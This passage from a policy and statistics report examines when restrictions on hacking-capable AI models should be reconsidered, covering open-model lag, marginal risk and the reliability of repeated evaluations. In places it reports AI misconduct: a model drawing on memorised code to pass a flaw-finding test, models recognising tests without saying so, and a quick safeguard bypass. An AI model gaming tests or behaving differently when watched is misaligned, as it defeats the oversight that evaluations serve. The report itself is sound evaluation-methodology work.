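That figure counts discovered flaws. A flaw stays open until somebody writes a fix and users install it, so the fall in risk depends on how many of the 10,000 the owners have repaired, which the figure doesn't measure.

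Even when companies publicise repairs, it can be hard to tell how many flaws have been fixed. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. CNA reported that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade site CyberScoop, reported that all of the vulnerabilities already had patches. These accounts don't match, and a proposed patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and users update. A reviewer who wanted to know how far the risk had fallen would have to ask the maintainers.

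Fixing a flaw can even raise the risk for a while. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they ship it to users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned published but unshipped Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Exploits this cheap make the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it much more dangerous than it used to be.

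Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, has argued that a restriction is useful mainly because it buys society time to adapt. Others will eventually build models with the same abilities, so holding one model back won't prevent their spread, but defenders can use the delay to prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly treats the months before open models catch up as "preparation time" for defenders.

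On this view, a restriction is temporary from the start. It is worth keeping while defenders are using the delay to fix weaknesses, and the case for it weakens as they finish or as a rival system arrives. Reviewers would then need to find out how many weaknesses in other people's software remain unfixed.

The main difficulty is that defenders adapt at very different speeds. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, observes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Six months may be plenty for a browser maker with a large security team but far too little for a hospital with old equipment. An average repair rate would not show this difference, which matters because attackers can choose the slowest targets.

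Rerunning the old capability test will not show that risk has fallen, because the test's simulated networks don't receive the repairs that real ones do. If Heron broke into 17 of the 50 simulated networks in January, it will break into about 17 in July, even if every real company has fixed the vulnerabilities that those networks imitate.

### Rival models catching up

Other developers may soon offer models as good as the restricted one, and some will publish the weights. The usual way to estimate how long open models take to catch up is to find the older closed model that a new open model matches and count the months between their releases.

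AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Epoch AI have all done this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for hacking. In the table, the lags for CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 come from the release dates of the models CAISI found similar to it.

| Tester | Open models | Abilities | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models of January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
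| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested April 2026) | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6–7 months |

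So a reasonable guess for the gap in hacking is four to seven months. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's average gap in overall ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

The measured lag of open models behind closed ones also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, which may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when the security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined.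 Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear how much memorisation distorts the comparison.

Whether anyone has caught up with a particular restricted model is harder to judge than an average lag suggests, because the answer depends on the test. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance, so on that test an open model had matched Mythos Preview within about four months of its announcement. But Barry's estimate of a 6–7 month lag, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures, which compare GLM-5.3 with the later Mythos 5, also vary by task. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at finding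 vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%) and well behind at exploiting them (54.4% to 78.0%).

These lags are about as long as the gap between scheduled reviews. A company that reconsiders a restriction every six months will often find at the first re-review that someone else has published a model roughly as good as the one it is holding back.

### Absolute and marginal risk

What the company should do then depends on which of the two risks it counts. A hypothetical example shows how much they can differ.

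Suppose criminals carry out 20 serious network attacks a year while an AI model called Heron is restricted. If Heron became public, there would be 100, because criminals would use it for 80 more. Then a rival publishes the weights of Kestrel, a model that is about as good. Attacks rise to 98 a year even though Heron is still restricted. If Heron became public as well, there would be 101. Criminals would use Heron for 80 of those attacks because it is easier to use than Kestrel, but nearly all of those attackers would otherwise have used Kestrel.

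| | Attacks a year with Heron restricted | Attacks a year with Heron public | Attacks that would use Heron (absolute risk) | Attacks that releasing Heron would add (marginal risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Kestrel | 20 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| After Kestrel | 98 | 101 | 80 | 3 |

Kestrel's arrival cuts the marginal risk of releasing Heron by 96%. The absolute risk is unchanged, and the world has become almost five times as dangerous. If the developer now announces that "the risk of release has fallen sharply", the statement is true of marginal risk, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the world has become safer.

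There is a good case for lifting the restriction anyway. Keeping it would prevent only three attacks a year and would deny Heron to everyone who wants it for defence. Some security researchers already complain that limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed, according to the Vanguard USA. Restricting the closed model may also push customers towards the open one. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes tests by the company Vals in which an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of hacking tasks on simulated networks, against 81% for an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners. An attack with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3. If releasing Heron with working safeguards drew some would-be attackers away from Kestrel, whose safeguards anyone can remove,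 the marginal risk could even be negative.

In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA used marginal risk as its test for open models. In its *Recommendations*, the agency advised the government to consider intervening once a model's marginal risks substantially outweigh its marginal benefits. It also wanted officials to monitor how long open models take to match a closed model's new ability, because restricting weights works best before the ability is public.

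One objection to the rule is that every developer can cite the others' releases to justify its own. If ten companies each release a model that adds three attacks a year, together they add 30. The rule also lets one developer's mistake spread to others. If five developers separately review equally dangerous models, each with a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one model is released by mistake is 41%, the same as for five reviews of one model. After one such release, the other developers can cite it and lift their own restrictions without making any further error.

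A second source can also add more risk than matching scores suggest, partly because it may be more reliable. Kimi K3 got through the simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. All of them can "complete the attack", but on a live network an intruder who fails nine times is much more likely to set off an alarm. A second source will also bring new users, since some criminals who could never assemble the hardware to run Kestrel could use Heron through a website. If Kestrel were a hosted service rather than a download, its owner could withdraw it, and the marginal risk of Heron would go back up.

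These objections narrow the case for lifting the restriction but don't defeat it. The case is strongest when the rival's weights are already public, the rival matches the restricted model in reliability as well as in its best result, and the developer plans to offer its own model through a monitored service. The case for publishing the developer's weights too is much weaker, because publication can't be undone and the comparison with the rival might be wrong.

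### Theft of the weights

If someone steals a restricted model's weights, the developer has no more control over the stolen copy than over a published one, so total danger rises. But the marginal risk of an official release falls, because some of the people the restriction was meant to stop already have the model. Judging release strictly by marginal risk would therefore let a developer cite its own security failure as a reason to lift the restriction. The strength of that reason depends on what the thief does with the copy. The restriction still works against everyone else if a foreign government keeps the copy to itself, but it does very little if the thief posts the weights online.

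Theft of a model is a single event, so its pace can't be measured in months, and the developer may not learn of it until much later. Distillation is a slower version, in which a competitor trains its own model on the restricted model's answers. According to CNA, OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts at distillation.

The consequences of a leak are a little easier to study, because publishing a comparable model's weights is similar to a leak. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert based the claim on GLM-5.3, which had been available for over a month with little public evidence of harm, and expected a leak to accelerate existing trends rather than cause a step change. By the end of October, after a wave of critical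 vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it.

The comparison probably understates the harm an April leak would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months, whereas a thief in April would have faced software that nobody had yet repaired. If Lambert is right even so, the original fears about Mythos were exaggerated, which would be a reason to correct the first estimate, not evidence that the risk had since fallen.

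### What a repeated test would detect

If a company repeats its January capability test with the same weights, tasks, tools and settings, the score should differ only by chance. Such a repeat is useful for measuring error, but it misses most of the ways R can change.

| Route | Usual direction | Best recent indication of speed | Would an exact repeat detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation and tools | Risk rises | Extra training: ExploitBench score from 24% to 54% in about two months (GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3) | No, because the repeat uses the old tools |
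| Safeguards improve or fail | Either | Reported bypass within two weeks of launch (Fable 5) | Only if the safeguards are on and the test includes the relevant attack |
| More or different users | Usually rises | From selected customers to all approved ones within weeks (GPT-6 Cyber) | No |
| Defenders repair weaknesses | Falls, sometimes after a brief rise | Over 10,000 flaws found within about five months (Glasswing), which is not a count of repairs | No, because the test targets keep their flaws |
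| Rival models catch up | Marginal risk falls, total danger rises | 4–7 months for hacking | No, unless the company tests the rival too |
| Theft of weights | Marginal risk falls, total danger rises | A single event, perhaps unnoticed | No |

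## How many reversals error alone would produce

Repeating a test exactly rarely gives the same score. When the score is near the limit, a small difference can change the decision. Reviewers can calculate how often this should happen when neither the model nor the world has changed, and a record of reversals means little until it is compared with that rate.

### The parts of an estimate

Suppose that assessors can put risk on the same scale as a test score, in percentage points. Each review's estimate is then

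E = R + B + e

R is the true risk, and B is the shared bias, which is the same in every review. The random error, e, varies between reviews, with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them are smaller than s in size and 95% are smaller than 2s. As before, the company restricts the model if E is above the limit, T.

Psychologists have used a similar formula for exams since the early twentieth century. It defines an observed score as a true score plus an error (Lee and Harris, 2025, *Reliability in Educational Measurement*). The true score is the average over endless repeats of the exam, so it corresponds to R + B, not R. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that AI tests need extra terms because question wording, model settings and surrounding context all shift a model's score systematically.

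Whether a mistake belongs in B or in e depends on what changes between reviews. The weakness of a hacking toolkit is part of B if every review uses that toolkit, but if each team of testers picks its own, the differences between toolkits are part of e. Lee and Harris say that no definition of a repeat is universally correct, and that investigators have to choose one to suit their purpose. A company that hires a new auditor for each review should therefore expect a larger s than it would get by running its own script twice in one night.

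### Two reviews of an unchanged model

Let p now be the chance that one review lifts the restriction. Two independent reviews disagree if the first lifts and the second restricts, or the reverse. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias in Single-Administration Decision Consistency Indexes*, use the same rule for pass/fail exams.

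With bell-curve errors, p depends only on how many standard deviations separate R + B from the limit:

| Position of R + B | Chance that one review lifts (p) | Chance that two reviews disagree | Average fall in score at the second review, if the first one restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s above the limit | 2% | 4% | 0.1s |
| 1s above | 16% | 27% | 0.3s |
| At the limit | 50% | 50% | 0.8s |
| 1s below | 84% | 27% | 1.5s |
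| 2s below | 98% | 4% | 2.4s |

Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, is close to the worst case. If its true success rate is 30%, it will average 15 break-ins in 50 attempts, exactly its limit. It will pass a single run 57% of the time, and two runs will give different results 49% of the time.

The next review of a restricted model can disagree with the last one only by lifting the restriction, which happens with probability p. This is 16% for a model one s above the limit, where the restriction is right (if there is no bias), and 84% for a model one s below it, where the restriction was a mistake. The reversal rate for a group of restricted models therefore depends on where those models fall relative to the limit.

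A formula in Baker (2026), *Psychometric Tests*, gives a rough estimate of how often error alone would reverse a restriction. It uses reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than error. Baker calculates how often two tests will put a random pair of people in the same order, and the same arithmetic shows how often two tests will put one model on the same side of the average. They agree 86% of the time with a reliability of 0.9, and 75% of the time with 0.7, a level that people often treat as good enough. So if the limit is in the middle of the range of models under review, error alone would reverse about 14% of restrictions in the first case and 25% in the second.

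If the limit is instead set to catch only the most dangerous 5% of models, Baker calculates that a test needs a reliability of about 0.9 just to catch four out of five of them.

### Why a restricted model tends to look safer next time

As described earlier, a retest after an unusually high score tends to come out lower, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The usual theory assumes that errors average out to zero within any group, but Lee and Harris note an exception for groups selected by their scores. Restricted models are such a group, because companies restrict the ones that score high.

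The last column of the table gives the size of the effect. A model right at the limit gets restricted only when its error is positive, and its score is then on average 0.8s too high. If s is 4 points, the model will seem about 3 points safer at the next review. The fall in score is largest for models that were well below the limit all along.

A standard correction is to pull an extreme score back towards the average of comparable cases:

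best estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × average

*Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) uses this formula for patients' scores. Suppose models like Heron average 10 break-ins and the test has a reliability of 0.6. The best estimate of Heron's true score, given its January score of 17, is then 0.6 × 17 + 0.4 × 10, or about 14, which is below the limit of 15. A second test will probably clear Heron, and on this evidence Heron should be cleared. The reversal would correct a mistake, even though Heron hasn't changed.

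The correction requires a suitable comparison group, though. New models are usually more capable than older ones, so adjusting a new model's estimate toward the average for last year's models would lower it too much.

Medicine has a better solution, which is to use a placebo group. People tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would improve even after taking a useless pill. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* explains that comparing them with a placebo group removes this effect, because its members improve by luck too. Few AI developers have a second group of equally alarming models that they could leave alone for comparison.

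### The smallest change that two reviews can detect

Subtracting the first estimate from the second removes the shared bias, because B is in both. This is a real advantage of repeating the same test, since even a badly biased test can measure change well. The random errors don't cancel. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so 95% of the differences for an unchanged model will be smaller than

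1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

If s is 4 points, two reviews have to differ by more than 11 points before error becomes an unlikely explanation.

Jacobson and Truax used this idea in their reliable change index, which tests whether a patient really improved during therapy. The index is the change in the patient's score divided by the standard deviation of the differences that would occur without any real change. A value above 1.96 counts as reliable. In their example, a patient goes from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale where that standard deviation is 4.74. The index is 15 / 4.74, or about 3.2, so the patient has almost certainly changed.

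To call a patient recovered, they also require the final score to cross a cut-off between the unwell and the healthy. A patient can cross the cut-off without a reliable change, just as a restricted model can cross its limit without one. For Heron, s is about 3.2 break-ins, so the fall from 17 to 13 gives an index of 0.9. Heron's count crossed the limit, but it would have had to fall to 8 to show a reliable change.

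The same formula gives a minimum useful interval between reviews. If risk drifts steadily in one direction, the time until the drift reaches the detectable size is

interval = 2.8s / drift per month

If s is 4 points and the drift is 1 point a month, the interval is about 11 months. With the same drift and an s of 1.5 points, it would be about four months. Four points is on the high side for rerunning one test, since *Accelerate Bench* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points between identical rounds. But a full review also varies with the testers and their tools, so 4 points does not seem too pessimistic.

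Even after eleven months, when the drift has just reached 2.8s, a review would detect it as a reliable change only half the time, because errors are as likely to hide some of the drift as to exaggerate it. The drift has to reach about 4s, which takes 16 months, before a review would detect it 80% of the time. A review after six months would detect the 6-point drift only 18% of the time.

Companies still have reason not to wait 16 months, because some changes are sudden and large, and a broken safeguard may move the score by far more than 11 points. But reviewers may miss a slow drift for years if they compare each new result only with the one from six months earlier, so they should also compare it with the original.

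More testing shortens the interval. Averaging n runs divides their random error by √n, so halving the detectable change takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Extra runs can't remove error shared by all runs in a review. Suppose the run-to-run error is 4 points and the choice of testers adds an independent error of 3 points. One run then has a total error of 5 points (√(16 + 9)). Sixteen runs reduce that to 3.2, but no number of runs by the same testers will bring it below 3.

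### The share of reversals that are real

Even a fairly good review process can produce mostly spurious reversals if real changes are rare. Let c be the share of cases in which the risk has truly changed enough to justify a different decision. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that a review reverses the decision in one of those cases. Let f be the false reversal rate, the chance that it reverses the decision in an unchanged case. The share of reversals that reflect real change is then

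cd / (cd + (1 − c)f)

If c is 10%, d is 80% and f is 15%, then in 1,000 re-reviews, reviewers reverse 80 of the 100 cases that changed and 135 of the 900 that didn't. Of those 215 reversals, 37% reflect a real change. An f of 15% is a reasonable assumption, since Baker's formula gives about that for a reliability of 0.9 and a limit in the middle of the range.

The answer depends heavily on c:

| Share of cases truly changed (c) | Real share if f = 5% | Real share if f = 15% | Real share if f = 25% |
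|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 64% | 37% | 26% |
| 30% | 87% | 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 94% | 84% | 76% |

All of these figures assume that d is 80%. The earlier point about triggers follows from them, because c might be 10% or less for a scheduled review and 50% or more for one that follows a confirmed bypass of the safeguards.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) gives figures for exam questions rather than restrictions. Cacioli put about 2,000 questions to two versions of a small Llama model, ten times each, and used the reliable change index to identify the questions the versions handled differently. Using only a single answer to each question, a tester would have found 329 changes, of which 83 were not reliable, so 75% of the apparent changes were real. The tester would also have missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes.

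In the formula, c was 21%, d was 58% and f was 5%. (The 83 are a quarter of the questions that seemed to change. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes them as a quarter of the unchanged questions.) Because the false reversal rate was so low, most apparent changes were real, even though the single answers missed many other real changes.

For restricted models nobody knows c, but a company could estimate f by repeating reviews of models that it has good reason to think unchanged. It could then work backwards from the overall reversal rate, r:

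c = (r − f) / (d − f)

With r at 21.5%, f at 15% and d at 80%, this gives the 10% in the example. If r were 15%, error alone would account for all the reversals.

The formula is not much use without a long record. If a company has re-reviewed 20 restrictions and f is 15%, error alone would produce three reversals on average, but it would produce five or more 17% of the time. The chance of error alone producing at least a given number of reversals falls below 5% only when that number reaches seven. The formula also leaves out reversals that come from a new standard or from outside pressure, so those have to be subtracted from the count first.

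### Repeated looks at an irreversible decision

Suppose each review has a 5% chance of wrongly lifting the restriction on a dangerous model. If the company can always withdraw access again, and decides afresh at every review, the chance that the model is wrongly open after any particular review stays at 5%. If lifting the restriction means publishing the weights, the chances accumulate, as in the earlier example of five reviews:

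chance of at least one false lift = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one reversal from error alone is 26% after six independent reviews and 46% after twelve. It would reach 46% in six years with twice-yearly reviews and in one year with monthly reviews.

A similar problem occurs in medical trials. Researchers who check a trial's results as they come in, and stop as soon as a result looks significant, are more likely to get a significant result by chance than if they checked only once. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this effect in 1969 for several types of data. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate, the overall rate is 8% after two checks, according to teaching slides from the University of Washington (2023). *Sequential Analysis*, a statistics textbook chapter, reports from the 1969 paper that the rate rises to 14% after five checks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

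These figures rise more slowly than those for independent reviews, which would reach 23% after five. Each check in a trial reuses all the earlier data, so successive results tend to agree. AI re-reviews would be closer to the independent case if reviewers run a fresh set of tests each time and ignore the old ones, and closer to the trial case if they add new evidence to a growing file and judge the whole file.

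The remedy in trials is to demand stronger evidence at each check. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe how McPherson's two-page note made this practical for doctors. McPherson showed that ten checks at the 5% level raise the overall error to nearly 20%, and that using a 1.07% level at each check brings it back to 5%.

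For twelve independent reviews of a restricted model, the chance of a false lift at each review would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%. In the bell-curve model, this means setting the limit for lifting about one s below the limit for restricting, or 4 points lower in the running example. A two-threshold rule does this, but it keeps some models restricted after their risk has fallen below the original limit.

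Later methods let researchers choose the number and timing of checks as they go, but *Sequential Analysis* requires that the decision to check not depend on the results so far. A developer that calls a review because its latest internal scores look good breaks this condition, so the true error rate will be higher than the calculated one.

### Agreement without accuracy

Most of these calculations assume that the errors in different reviews are independent. They seldom are, because the same people often run the same tests with the same tools. If the errors in two reviews have a correlation of 0.5, the reviews will disagree about a model at the limit 33% of the time instead of 50%. At a correlation of 0.9, they will disagree 14% of the time. Each review is still as likely to be wrong, but its errors are more likely to match those of the previous review.

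Shared bias can make reviews agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer. Suppose a model's true risk is 2s above the limit, but weak elicitation lowers every estimate by 4s. The estimates then centre 2s below the limit. Two reviews will agree 96% of the time, nearly always in favour of lifting a restriction that should stay. Lee and Harris note that bias can make a test less valid without making it less reliable.

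Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a consistency statistic may reveal little about accuracy. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, so that it was known which of ten required points each contained, and had the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. On the 180 answers with usable marks, the model credited missing points 10.4% of the time and overlooked points that were present 0.1% of the time. A standard measure of consistency was 0.522 for these marks and 0.523 for perfect ones.

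The marker's errors clustered, which was one reason for the match. When Zhu simulated the same number of errors scattered at random, the measure fell to 0.470. If a marker with this bias graded a test of dangerous knowledge, it would overstate the model's capability at every review, and the results would be consistent across reviews.

A reversal rate can also be low simply because few cases are close to the limit. In one of Brennan and Lee's simulations, two sittings of the same 20-question exam gave the same verdict for 78% of candidates when the pass mark was 9, and for 97% when it was 3. The exam was no better at the lower mark, but nearly everybody passed, so the verdicts would have matched for 95% of candidates by chance. A company that restricts only models far above its limit will rarely reverse a decision, even with a mediocre test.

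Reviewers' attachment to the earlier decision also lowers the reversal rate. Suppose that in half of the 1,000 re-reviews described above, the reviewers confirm the existing decision without weighing the new evidence. Reversals fall from 215 to about 108, so the process looks more stable. The share of reversals that reflect real changes is still 37%, because true and false reversals fall in the same proportion. But the reviewers now miss 60 of the 100 real changes instead of 20.

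Zhu could measure accuracy because there was an answer key, but no equivalent exists for a restricted model because nobody can observe the harm it would have done if everyone had been able to use it. Companies can check parts of the estimate against outside evidence, as Heron's developer did with the security firms' reports from live networks.

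## Whether AI tests and expert verdicts repeat

The calculations so far treated the random error, s, as a known number. In practice, its size depends on what differs between two assessments of the same model. Evaluators may repeat the same prompts, reword them, replace some of the tasks, switch to new software, or use different expert judges. Researchers have measured the effect of each of these, mostly on publicly available models. Rerunning an identical test often gives nearly the same score, but changing the tasks, software or judges can change the score a lot. Six months after the first review, at least one of those three has usually changed.

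### The same prompts again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request on one try and answer it on the next. Most safety tests use each prompt only once or a few times, so they can miss these failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection of safety tests. With three tries per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 tries per prompt, every model failed on some tries, and each had fewer prompts with no failures than it had with three tries.

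Part of the drop in spotless prompts comes from trying each prompt more times. In the calibration runs, Google's small Gemma model gave a bad answer 5.5% of the time. A prompt that fails at that rate will pass three tries in a row 84% of the time, but it has almost no chance of passing 100 in a row. Three tries per prompt still give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, though a less precise one. By the 2.8s rule, if an unchanged model fails 5% of the time, the failure rates from two runs of 270 answers (90 prompts, three tries each) can differ by up to about 3.7 percentage points through chance. With 9,000 answers per run, they can differ by up to about 0.6 points.

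Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, goes too far in concluding that shallow testing substantially underestimates the risk. Shallow testing underestimates how many prompts can ever cause a failure, but not how often the model fails on average. This companion paper covers the same four models and gives the same calibration figures, so it doesn't independently replicate the finding. A re-review would not need 100 tries per prompt, since Broadwater found that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 tries.

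The definition of a failure made a bigger difference. These rates all come from the same 9,000 answers per model:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma's rate relative to GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 times |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 times |
| All of those, plus gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 times |

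If a company counted only harmful answers as failures in January, then counted gibberish too in July, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would seem to have become six times worse. Broadwater also raised the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 0 to 0.8. As the temperature rose, this model's failure rate on the broadest definition fell from about 8% to 3%, while the other three models' rates barely changed.

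### Rewording the question

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measured how models' answers changed when questions were repeated or reworded. It tested attitudes to gambles, not dangerous abilities. The researchers offered each model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (imaginary points) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and estimated how large the sure amount had to be before the model preferred it to the gamble. They then rephrased the prompt in 37 ways, tried 31 versions with an added sentence that shouldn't matter, and varied the order of the options and the format of the answer.

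Three of the four leading models hardly moved. On repeats of an identical prompt, the standard deviation of the switching point was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.034 for Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5 it was 0.312. Rewording also affected Opus 5 the most. Its switching point varied by about 0.9 tokens across the rephrasings, even without the most extreme fifth of them, and by 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven choices together or one at a time. (The paper's results section describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but a larger standard deviation means less stability, and a later passage names the other three as near-perfectly stable.)

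The researchers attribute this to newer models increasingly calculating the gamble's expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased. They found some support for this in realistic scenarios. Models gave steady answers when the prompt stated the consequence of a bad outcome, such as a bridge closing, but their answers shifted more when nothing in the prompt settled whether to pursue a goal or hold back. Many safety tests probably resemble the second kind, since a model that gets an ambiguous request about a virus has to decide whether to help.

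Answers that are stable under one set of conditions may also change under another. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the token game were almost perfectly repeatable, and it was neutral about risk when the stakes were $10. At $10 million it was noticeably cautious, giving up about 8% of a gamble's expected value for a sure payment. Repeating the $10 test would not have revealed this caution.

### New tasks and new tools

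The best public record of what happens when an evaluator revises its methods comes from METR. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR runs a model on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

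In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53 and moved to different testing software. METR (2026) then re-estimated 14 models. In March METR (2026) tried several other ways of analysing the results for Claude Opus 4.6. No model in the table changed between the two estimates:

| What METR changed | Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and software | GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
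| Tasks and software | GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Software only, old tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
| Software only, old tasks | GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |
| Software only, new tasks | o3 | 116 min | 119 min | +3% |
| Left out the public tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| Counted every task under 15 minutes as a success | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 9 h | −25% |

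If a developer restricted every model with a horizon above three hours, the January revision alone would have moved GPT-5 from unrestricted to restricted. The revision also increased GPT-5's horizon from 16 to 59 times that of GPT-4's version 1106, which would matter to anyone using the ratio to judge marginal risk.

METR attributes most of the change in the estimates to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the change in software, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old software. It adds that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, which is true of six of the seven models for which it lists a change (the exception is GPT-4's version 1106). But this is a lenient check, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets overlapped heavily.

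In the last row of the table, Opus 4.6 has a shorter horizon even though it is given more successes, because of how the curve is fitted. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a gentle slope, which also keeps predicted success above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR also corrected an error in its fitting method in March, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% without anyone rerunning a test.

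METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that would take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Rerunning about two-thirds of these tasks therefore adds no information, which helps explain why the score depends so much on which tasks are in the set.

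The software around a model can matter even more than it did for METR. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize organisation uses to test AI systems. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in ARC Prize's own measurement and 99% with a different adapter, the software that connects the model to the games, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That adapter preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, according to Research & Development World. The right score for a re-review depends on which adapter users will have. If customers can get the better one, 63% is an underestimate. A reviewer who switches to it between January and July will record a 36-point rise even if the model hasn't changed.

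Some test results would almost certainly repeat. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected to resist every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would be unlikely to succeed 12 times out of 12. The time taken to break in would vary more between repeats, because the fastest run took just over five hours and the median run about 15.

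A test that a model always passes is of little use at the next review, because the score can't go any higher. Mougan and colleagues list the ability to detect meaningful changes in performance as one requirement of a suitable evaluation, which rules out saturated tests. METR has the same problem with its longest tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) noted that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. Harder tasks would solve this but would cause another break in the series.

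### Models that recognise a test

Comparing test results from two dates assumes that the model behaved in the tests roughly as it would outside them, or at least that any difference stayed the same. This assumption is less reliable when models can tell that they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the earlier model was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in its reasoning.

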